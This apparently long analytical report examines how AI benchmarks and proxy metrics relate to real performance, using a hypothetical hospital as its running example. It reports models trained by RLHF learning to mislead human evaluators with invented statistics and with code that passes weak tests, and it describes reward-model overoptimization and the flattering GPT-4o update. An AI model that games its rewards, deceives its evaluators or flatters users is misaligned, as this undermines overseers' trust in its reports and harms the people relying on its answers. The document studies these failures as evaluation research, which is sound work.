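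Agreement with physicians is a proxy for safety, and urgent care differs from renewing a long-standing prescription. The four or so cases of disagreement matter more than the percentage of agreement, because they could be harmless differences of opinion or dangerous mistakes. The review of early renewals is better evidence because it covers the actual task. But even if physicians found no dangerous errors among 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. The pilot can produce better evidence if Utah tracks and publishes patient outcomes.

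Hospitals get plenty of advice on what to ask for. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of evaluation and governance, recommends that they match the depth of testing to the clinical risk, include tests of robustness and simulated workflows, and reassess a model after each update. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance, also voluntary, that includes monitoring a tool's quality after it goes into use.

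In a 2023 survey of US hospitals, published in *Health Affairs* in 2025, only 61% of those using predictive models said they had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients' data, and only 44% had checked for bias. Most of these models were older software that predicts events such as readmission. Such predictions are easier to check than a drafted reply because the hospital soon learns whether they were right, so hospitals may check language models less often.

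### The case for shared benchmarks

Shared benchmarks became popular because they measured progress better than demonstrations did. After the ALPAC report of 1966, US agencies spent little on machine translation for years, and speech recognition also had a bad reputation. The linguist Mark Liberman has described how funders struggled to tell real progress from impressive demonstrations. In the mid-1980s DARPA began to support speech research in which every team worked on the same data and a neutral agency scored the results. Teams could no longer choose the examples that suited their own system, and they could see which of their rivals' methods worked.

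The same arrangement later helped persuade sceptics that neural networks worked. In 2012 a neural network made errors on 15.3% of the images in the ImageNet contest, compared with 26.2% for the next best team's entry. Because all the entries were tested on the same images, nobody could attribute the result to a favourable choice of examples.

Common tests also expose false or mistaken claims. In September 2024 the developer of Reflection 70B announced scores that would have made it the best openly available model. Independent testers ran the model on the same kinds of test and could not reproduce the scores. A claim that users loved the model would have been much harder to check.

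These are strong reasons to keep shared benchmarks for comparing models. Approving a model for use is more demanding because the score itself matters as well as the ranking. Suppose a test overrates every coding model by 24 points. The ranking is still correct, but a company that requires a score of 60% will approve a model whose patches its programmers would accept only 36% of the time.

Such errors also don't always affect every model equally. In METR's study, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had between 60 and 63 patches that passed the tests and went to the maintainers. They looked almost equal on the benchmark, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. The benchmark was a poor guide to the differences among these three models, although it did distinguish them well from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had only 30 such patches.

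Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found that 29 no longer separated the leading models well. This problem affected 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old, but also 42.9% of those less than two years old.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. When DARPA funded the wrong speech recognition team because of a misleading score, it lost some money and could correct the error at the next funding round. A hospital that approves the wrong triage system may not learn of its mistake until patients have been harmed, and may never learn of it if nobody links their outcomes to the system's advice.

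A shared benchmark still helps that hospital narrow the choice. If it has 12 candidates and can test only three on its own patients' messages, it can reasonably drop the ones that do badly on a sound public test. It should set the cut-off low, because some public tests mark correct answers wrong, and a model a few points behind the leader may be the safest of the 12.

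## What selection and training do to a proxy

A hospital that uses a public test to cut 12 candidate systems to three, then buys the one its staff rate highest, has selected on two proxy metrics in a row. Selecting systems is a good use of a metric, but the top-scoring system is often one whose score was too high, so its score is less trustworthy than the others. Training a system to score well can further weaken the link between the score and the target property.

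In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone uses them to control events. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is too strong, because many measures remain useful after people start aiming at them. How much usefulness a measure loses depends on why it differs from what it is meant to measure and on how hard people optimize for it.

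### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from ordinary error in the proxy. Suppose patients' ratings of drafted replies depend partly on how much the replies helped and partly on which patients happened to answer the survey. The top-rated system is probably both good and lucky, so the hospital should expect it to be worse than its rating suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this happens with any inexact measure.

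*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the link between a proxy and its target holds over the usual range but fails outside it. Rewriting discharge notes from a grade 14 reading level to grade 7 probably helps patients. Getting them down to grade 2 may require dropping conditions such as "unless you have kidney disease". *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the link can fail abruptly. A hospital that had checked only ordinary notes would have no warning of the failure.

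*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy without changing whatever made it correlate with the target. Patients may approve of replies that mention their family or job, because clinicians who write such replies usually know the patient's history well. A developer who noticed this could have the model mention the patient's family in every draft. Approval might rise, but the model would have no more information about the patient's illness.

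*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. If the hospital pays a vendor a bonus for high approval ratings, the vendor could show the rating button only after routine refill requests, which nearly always go well. The average would rise without any change to the replies. Manheim and Garrabrant call such cases cobra effects, after a story in which officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them to collect the money.

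### Choosing the best of twenty

The regressional case is easy to calculate. Suppose the hospital scores 20 candidate systems and the scores follow a bell curve. The best of the 20 will on average score about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the score and the target property have a correlation of r, the expected gain in the target is r × 1.87 standard deviations, which is 1.12 for a correlation of 0.6 and 0.37 for 0.2.

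| Candidates | Average top score | Gain in target, r = 0.6 | Gain in target, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.12 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 0.65 |

A better metric improves selection more here than a longer list of candidates does. Choosing among five systems with a metric that has a 0.6 correlation with the target gives a larger gain than choosing among 1,000 with a metric that has a 0.2 correlation. With 20 candidates, the chosen system has about a 35% chance of being worse than average on the target if the correlation is 0.2, compared with about 10% if it is 0.6.

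Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how far to discount a high score. If the proxy is the target plus independent, normally distributed error, then:

expected target lead = proxy lead × variance of target ÷ (variance of target + variance of error)

At a correlation of 0.6, the fraction is 0.36, so a system that scores one point above average on the hospital's rating scale should be about 0.36 points better than average in reality. If the hospital measured every system equally precisely, it should still choose the one with the highest score, but expect a smaller advantage than it measured.

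These calculations assume that:

- the proxy and the target follow a joint bell curve, so each extra point on the proxy is worth the same at the top as in the middle
- the candidates are independent draws from the population in which someone measured the correlation
- nobody has tuned a candidate to the score.

The gain can be much smaller if errors are usually modest but occasionally very large. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 among ordinary systems, but one system in 20 has a manner that raters love, which raises its score by six standard deviations without improving its quality. There is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 candidates has this manner, and if any do, one of them will almost certainly win. The expected gain in the target then falls from 1.12 to about 0.51. The hospital would overestimate this gain even if it correctly measured the correlation across all systems, because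 that correlation would be 0.36, which implies a gain of 0.68.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses this more generally. If the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law is weak: selection still helps, but by less than the scores suggest. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, the correlation between score and target becomes negative among the top scores. The hospital would then do better with a model that scores well than with the one that scores highest.

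The effect is similar when the link between the score and quality reverses at high scores. Suppose quality rises by 0.6 for each standard deviation of the score up to 1.5, and falls by 2 for each one after that. A system that scores 1.5 is 0.9 better than average. One that scores 1.87, typical for the best of 20, is only 0.16 better, and one that scores 2.51, typical for the best of 100, is 1.12 worse than average. The hospital would therefore end up with a worse system by choosing the top scorer from 100 candidates instead of 20.

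### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the best-documented case of selection on user approval. In the NOHARM study, when the site was called LMArena, its ratings were only a moderate guide to models' safety. Visitors to the public site type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare a tie.

The share of votes a model wins would be a poor rating because some models face stronger opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a rating R such that:

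chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

The ratings are the ones that best fit all the votes. Leaving out ties, a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of votes, and one with a 10-point lead 51.4%. Not every pair of models has to be compared, because if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the formula implies that A would usually beat C. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method also assumes nobody has picked which results to count.

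Singh and colleagues argue that the site's rules broke this assumption. Developers could test several private versions of a model at once, then release one and leave the other scores unpublished. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

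The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width they had chosen arbitrarily, and that this width determined the result. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and found that it shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive.

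Luck alone could plausibly produce Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance gives a model's rating a standard deviation of about 6 points. The highest-rated of 27 identical versions would then be overrated by about 13 points.

Singh and colleagues also submitted real models to Arena's leaderboard. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Arena correctly replied that the first difference was within the margin of error, and the margins for the second pair also overlapped. Close ranks therefore mean little, but two pairs of models are too few to show how much a developer gains from private testing.

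*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that sets out the operators' case, usefully distinguishes versions that score higher by luck from versions that voters actually prefer. Fresh votes correct for the luck, and the note argues that finding the preferred versions is part of a benchmark's job. This is a good answer for a deployer who wants to know what voters prefer. But fresh votes don't help a deployer who wants to know whether the models' responses are correct, because voters will still reward the same appealing manner.

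In their first public reply, Arena's operators said that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison thought this missed the main objection, which is that a developer can use the private scores to choose which model to release. Arena offered a partial remedy in a later reply. When a developer has tested more than 10 models in parallel, the site will mark the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and to cap the number of private versions, for example at three.

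Developers can also train on the data they collect from the site. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixes with different shares of Arena data. When the share increased from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge, so the same gain might not appear in people's votes. But a large gain on one test with little improvement elsewhere is consistent with the model having learned to suit the test.

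### Adjusting for style and length

Arena's researchers have tried to separate the substance of a model's answers from their style. In 2024, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, added answer length and the use of headings, bold text and lists to the ranking calculation. The calculation then estimates how much each feature affects votes and how the models would rank without these advantages.

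The ranking changed noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length mattered far more than the other features. In 2025 Arena added emoji and tone to these features, and Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell while Claude 3.7 rose. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Rewarding that tone would be a bad incentive for a model that has to tell a patient on methotrexate that a fever needs attention today.

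The adjusted ranking may still differ from the true one. Like AlpacaEval's correction for length, the adjustment may remove some real quality, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. It also covers only the features someone thought to measure, so it can miss a confident falsehood that is short and free of emoji. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that correcting an LLM judge for length raised its correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, but Chatbot Arena also measures preference, so the closer agreement doesn't show that the corrected ranking is right.

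Votes carry information about ability. In a working paper, the economist El Hadi Caoui estimates that gains in model intelligence account for 61% of the average user's benefit from improved models, and 71% of the benefit in coding. If that is roughly right, a developer that climbs the leaderboard has usually improved its model's ability as well as its style.

### From choosing a system to training one

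Selection can only find the best existing system, while training can produce answers that nobody has seen before. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement, which is a proxy for whether the answer is right.

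Gao and colleagues measured what happens as this training continues. Human ratings were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a large "gold standard" reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n* sampling, in which n answers are generated and the one with the highest score is kept.

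At first the proxy score and the gold score both rose. Then the gold score levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept rising, which Gao and colleagues call *overoptimization*. For best-of-n sampling, they found that the gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a statistical measure of how far the answers have moved from the original model's. The constant α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β describes how quickly errors offset that improvement. The gold score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it would peak at d = 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4 the gain would be zero.

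Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed error alone cannot produce this fall, because it only makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy. Either the errors had a different distribution or one of the other mechanisms also contributed. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally improved gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

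These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now outdated, but later studies found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in newer methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The pattern persisted after correcting for answer length, so these models exploited more than length.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the amount of preference data to the law. Its gold model had 70 billion parameters and its proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and its formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. A developer could use a law like this to estimate how far it can safely optimise with the comparisons it has. But the experiments again treated a reward model's score as the truth, so the law does not cover mistakes that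 people make when they judge answers.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage or ten minutes to judge a program, without knowing whether the model had written it before or after training.

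Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the passages, one trained on earlier evaluators' verdicts and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because pilot evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
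|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, evaluators' verdicts | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly improved. After the model was trained on earlier evaluators' verdicts, people misjudged 58.5% of its answers about passages, which is worse than chance. The trained model invented more persuasive evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted itself less when it argued for a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' tests but failed more thorough ones.

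The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models improved and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, 2026). The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the model received only the first few hundred in training. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could not distinguish a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

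A rerun of the experiment with Arena votes used a newer model and the full passages, and the model reasoned before answering. Training then raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. When the rerun went back to the shortened passages, the newer model learned little, but unlike in the original experiment, accuracy did not fall as reward rose.

Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole passage either. The critics' objection is still strong, since a developer would normally try to give the reward model what it needs to recognise a correct answer. But the critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests on people. The programming task was less affected, with about a third of its problem descriptions cut short.

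Both results fit the best-of-twenty calculation. Without access to the passage, a reward model gives scores that have almost no correlation with correctness, so training on them can improve little except persuasiveness. With access, its scores contain information about correctness, and training on them makes the answers better. The original experiment is still good evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained to persuade, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a model.

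### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

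| Check before release | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Standard tests, including maths, coding and personality | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Safety tests, mostly for malicious use | No reason to stop the release |
| Expert testers' own conversations | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for excessive flattery | OpenAI had none |

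OpenAI released the update because it trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because it measured approval, which the update had also trained the model on. A test of flattery or a measure of whether users made better decisions might have revealed it.

This account is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the update combined several changes, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI had an interest in presenting the problem as a fixable mistake, but it also published details that reflect badly on its judgement. It promised to add tests for flattery and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good.

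### When optimising a proxy still helps

Developers still have reason to optimise proxies. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the first part of the optimisation improved the gold score, and the corrected version of Wen and colleagues' experiment made the model much more accurate. Optimising a proxy is likely to keep helping when the proxy is very informative about the target, its errors are modest and have many unrelated causes, and the systems still resemble those used to check the link between proxy and target. These conditions usually hold when a system is improving from careless drafts to competent ones, but they may not when developers are trying to gain the last few points of approval for an excellent system.

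Combining several metrics helps if their errors differ. Suppose two metrics each correlate at 0.6 with the target and have independent errors of the same size. Their average correlates at 0.73, and the expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring of 20 candidates rises from 1.12 to 1.36 standard deviations. If a warm tone raises both scores, averaging them helps little. Raters must also be able to tell the qualities being scored apart. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that scoring each quality separately made LLM judges noticeably better, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' judgements.

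Another remedy is to stop early, while the target is still improving, but a developer needs some measurement of the target itself to know when to stop. Gao and colleagues tried a common precaution, penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In their set-up, the penalty only had the same effect as stopping sooner and gave no better gold score for the same distance moved.

The hospital could tune its drafting model in stages for patients' approval, have a pharmacist check a sample of drafts after each stage, and keep the last version before dangerous errors increased. The pharmacist would have to check about 1,100 drafts per stage to have an 80% chance of noticing that the rate of dangerous errors had doubled from 2% to 4%.

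The pharmacist's check works because nobody has used it to select or train a model. If the hospital starts using it to choose among 20 versions, the winner's result will be partly luck, and the hospital will need a fresh set of drafts to find out how many errors that version makes. If the developer also trains the model on the pharmacist's verdicts, fresh drafts won't be enough, because the model may have learned to avoid only the errors that this pharmacist notices.

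## Checking a metric against related measures and real cases

Having a pharmacist check 1,100 drafts after each stage of tuning is expensive, and a trial with patients costs far more. Some checks on a metric use only existing records and test results. The hospital can compare exam scores with decisions in its own patients' records, compare several metrics with one another, or use a statistical model to estimate what a large set of scores has in common. These checks are better at showing that a metric is bad than at confirming that it is good.

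### Matching exam questions to hospital cases

If a licensing exam has criterion validity, models that do well on it should also do well on real cases. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Norcini and colleagues of how exam scores relate to doctors' long-term success, but see no compelling reason to assume that the exams serve the same purpose for language models. A model with a high mark may have little besides textbook knowledge, without the years with patients that a high-scoring doctor usually has.

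Alaa and colleagues looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. In 60% of them, researchers had tested models on public benchmarks built from medical exams, and MedQA was the most popular. They then checked MedQA against the records of a large academic medical centre:

1. They classified the correct answer to each question as a drug or a diagnosis and looked up its code in a standard medical vocabulary.
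2. They used the code to find ten physicians' notes that mentioned the drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan", where physicians record their conclusions.
3. They tested each model on the questions and on the decisions in the matching cases.
4. They took the questions a model had answered correctly and calculated the share of matching cases it also got right. They called this share α:

α = P(correct on the real case | correct on MedQA)

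Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly, and those questions have 1,000 matching cases. An α of 0.29 means the model gets 290 of those cases right.

| Model | MedQA | Real cases | α | Real cases matching missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
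| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other three, on the assumption that every question had the same number of cases.

GPT-4 did much better than Llama 3 on the exam but much worse on the real cases, so a hospital that chose between them by exam score would have picked the wrong one for this task. Across all seven models, the correlation between the two kinds of accuracy is about −0.06, calculated from the published table. Alaa and colleagues give no coefficient and describe the correlation as modest, which seems to overstate it.

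Seven models are far too few to show whether MedQA is a good guide or a very bad one, since the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.78 to 0.73. GPT-4 also often gave no answer on the real notes, and leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.18. All seven models are now old. Alaa and colleagues also name eight models but report results for only seven, and they call GPT-4 the top scorer on MedQA although PMY MedLlama scored higher.

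They expected α to approach 1 if MedQA were perfectly valid, but it was only slightly higher than each model's overall accuracy on real cases. This is a harsh standard. If real cases were harder than exam questions and every model scored exactly 30 points lower on them, α would be well below 1, but MedQA would still rank the models in the right order.

Overall accuracy is also a poor comparison for α because it includes the cases that α covers. It is better to compare α with accuracy on the cases that match questions the model got wrong. PMY MedLlama got 45% of cases right when it had answered the matching question correctly, and about 9% when it had answered incorrectly. For GPT-4, the difference was only about three percentage points. So for most of these models, exam answers helped predict which cases the model would get right, even though total scores didn't help in choosing a model.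 This may be partly because some diagnoses are easy to name in any setting.

Matching cases by a shared answer is another weakness. A question whose answer is methotrexate may describe an ectopic pregnancy, which doctors sometimes treat with the drug, while most hospital notes that mention it concern arthritis or similar diseases. A model could know how to treat one condition and not the other. Alaa and colleagues accept that a shared answer may not be the best measure of clinical similarity and suggest that clinicians help define a better one. The records also show what a physician decided, which may have been wrong.

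Differences between the MedQA exam and real hospital notes help explain the gap in models' accuracy between the two. MedQA provides a list of possible answers, and every model did worse when the researchers made the list longer. The exam's case descriptions contain little irrelevant detail, while real notes are full of it. MedQA also focuses more on diagnosis and less on treatment than the hospital's notes do.

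*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a similar gap between knowledge and its use. Physicians wrote 1,536 test items in Chinese, and each medical claim in the scoring criteria links to a source passage. Ten models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 on knowledge of guidelines, but between 0.182 and 0.447 on scenarios based on real laboratory results. In these scenarios, the models averaged 0.770 for picking out the relevant information, 0.165 for matching it to evidence and 0.160 for making recommendations.

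The order of the models also changed between levels, which is unsurprising because the knowledge scores span only 0.022, another case of range restriction. The scenarios are closer to practice than an exam is, but the answers are still scored against a rubric. A sensible recommendation could lose points for leaving out specific evidence that the rubric requires, so the low scores don't mean that most of the advice was dangerous.

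The imaginary hospital could run its own version of the MedQA experiment with old portal messages whose outcomes it knows. It would need about 20 systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6 between exam score and accuracy, and about 85 systems for a correlation of 0.3. Several versions of the same model would provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. Few hospitals could test that many systems, but they could pool their results. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals check public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the results, so that no patient data leave the hospital.

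Benchmark developers could also do more of this checking. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) includes a checklist item on whether a medical benchmark's scores correlate with clinical performance. It gives one point for a theoretical discussion and the maximum of two for preliminary evidence. This is a reasonable way to encourage a neglected practice, but a comparison between models and experts can be enough for full marks, even if no one has examined patient outcomes.

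### Crossing concepts with methods

Cases with known outcomes are scarce, so evaluators more often compare metrics with each other. The standard procedure comes from Campbell and Fiske's 1959 paper on convergent and discriminant validity. They proposed measuring at least two concepts by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in a table called the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

Suppose the hospital asks physicians and an LLM judge to score the same 200 drafts for fluency and for safety. The correlations below are invented.

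| | Physicians: fluency | Physicians: safety | Judge: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: safety | 0.45 | | |
| Judge: fluency | 0.60 | 0.30 | |
| Judge: safety | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The hospital should start with the pairs that measure the same concept by different methods. The physicians and the judge agree fairly well about fluency (0.60) but hardly at all about safety (0.25). The judge's scores therefore have some convergent validity for fluency but little for safety.

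Discriminant validity depends on how these correlations compare with those between different qualities. The judge's safety score correlates more strongly with the physicians' fluency ratings (0.35) than with their safety ratings (0.25), and much more strongly with its own fluency score (0.75). The simplest explanation is that the judge gives well-written drafts high marks for safety. The physicians' safety and fluency ratings are also correlated (0.45). The physicians may be doing the same to a lesser extent, or careful drafts may be both safer and better written.

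Unreliable ratings complicate this, because random error lowers every correlation it touches. Psychologists estimate what the correlation would be without the error by dividing by the square root of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

A reliability of 1 means no random error. Physicians often disagree about whether a draft is correct, so suppose their safety ratings have a reliability of 0.4 and the judge's safety scores have a reliability of 0.9. Correcting for random error then raises the correlation between the two from 0.25 to 0.42. If the physicians' fluency ratings have a reliability of 0.8, their correlation with the judge's safety scores rises from 0.35 to 0.41, so the judge's safety scores no longer correlate more strongly with the physicians' fluency ratings than with their safety ratings. But the correlation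 between the judge's own safety and fluency scores rises to 0.83 if both have a reliability of 0.9, so the hospital should still suspect that the judge barely distinguishes safety from fluency.

Even a good matrix would not have shown that the drafts were safe, because the physicians and the judge could share a bias, such as trusting a confident tone.

### Comparing 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to public benchmarks. They tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 on capabilities such as reasoning and 39 on safety, including social bias and the refusal of harmful requests. Nobody has built a test of every concept in every format, so they could not fill in a complete matrix. Instead, they gave benchmarks with similar aims the same label, ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated how well the rankings agreed.

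The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks, four because the best model barely beat the typical one and four because the answer format distorted the rankings. One of the second group, bAbI, came with an instruction to reply in a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers, and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

The table gives the main results for the remaining 48 benchmarks. The correlations compare rankings, so 1 means the same order of models and −1 means the reverse order.

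| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Average agreement within capability concepts, minus that within safety concepts | 0.29 |
| Agreement within a capability concept, minus that between different ones (excluding summarisation) | 0.00 |
| Correlation between refusing harmful requests and avoiding needless refusals | −0.42 |
| Agreement between race and gender scores on one bias benchmark, minus that between two benchmarks for the same group | 0.72 |
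| BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning tests, minus that with bias tests | 0.15 |

Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. For bias, refusal and detecting unsafe text, many correlations between them were near zero or negative. If a vendor reports that its model is among the least biased on one test, a hospital can't assume that it would do well on another.

Desai and colleagues rightly do not conclude that these tests are badly made, because safety may have many dimensions that need not correlate, and it can depend on the task, the user and society's standards. They compare this with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone, and would still be useful if those signs had little correlation with one another. A hospital should therefore ask which kind of harm a safety test covers and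 look for a separate test of each kind that matters.

The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because models that ranked high on one reasoning test ranked about as high on knowledge tests as on other reasoning tests. High scores for knowledge, reasoning and comprehension are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three. A general ability could produce this pattern even if the narrower abilities are real, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for general ability.

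Refusal tests show that discriminant validity is achievable. A model can look safe on a refusal test by declining nearly everything, including harmless requests, so researchers created tests of over-refusal. If those tests work, a very cautious model should do well on refusal tests and badly on over-refusal tests, and the correlation of −0.42 between the two fits this. A hospital that wants a model to answer questions about overdoses but not to help someone plan one would need both kinds of test.

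### The effect of format

Bias scores depended strongly on the benchmark used. A model's gender bias score on one benchmark predicted its racial bias score on the same benchmark much better than its gender bias score on a different one. A model that shows one kind of prejudice may well show the other, so agreement within a benchmark is not necessarily a fault, but poor agreement between benchmarks on the same kind of bias is harder to justify.

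Desai and colleagues also tested whether benchmarks with the same scoring method resemble one another. They sorted the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks into three formats: multiple choice, free answers that a program compares with a key, and free answers that an LLM judge scores. In a regression that included both shared format and shared concept, format had about twice the weight of concept (0.275 and 0.138). When they sorted the benchmarks only by whether an LLM judge scored them, the weight for format rose to 0.526 and the weight for concept disappeared.

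This result is weaker than it appears. In that comparison, every benchmark with an LLM judge measured refusal, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks used an LLM judge. Format and concept therefore nearly coincided, so a regression can't separate their effects well. The exception, a multiple-choice test of refusal, produced rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice tests, which supports the authors' view, but it is only one benchmark. Having LLM judges score some of the reasoning tests would give a fairer comparison.

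The bias benchmark BBQ is a clearer case of a test that may not measure what its label suggests. In one question, the model reads only that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The difference in correlation was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

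Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 at its release and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A rise in accuracy from one model to the next could reflect better reasoning with no change in bias. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers report accuracy more often.

Refusals can make a score ambiguous too. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, so a low score suggests that a model is safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of 1,000 questions, and Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. A model that has the knowledge but refuses to answer can therefore score the same as one that lacks it, even though the first could supply that knowledge if someone later found a way around its refusals.

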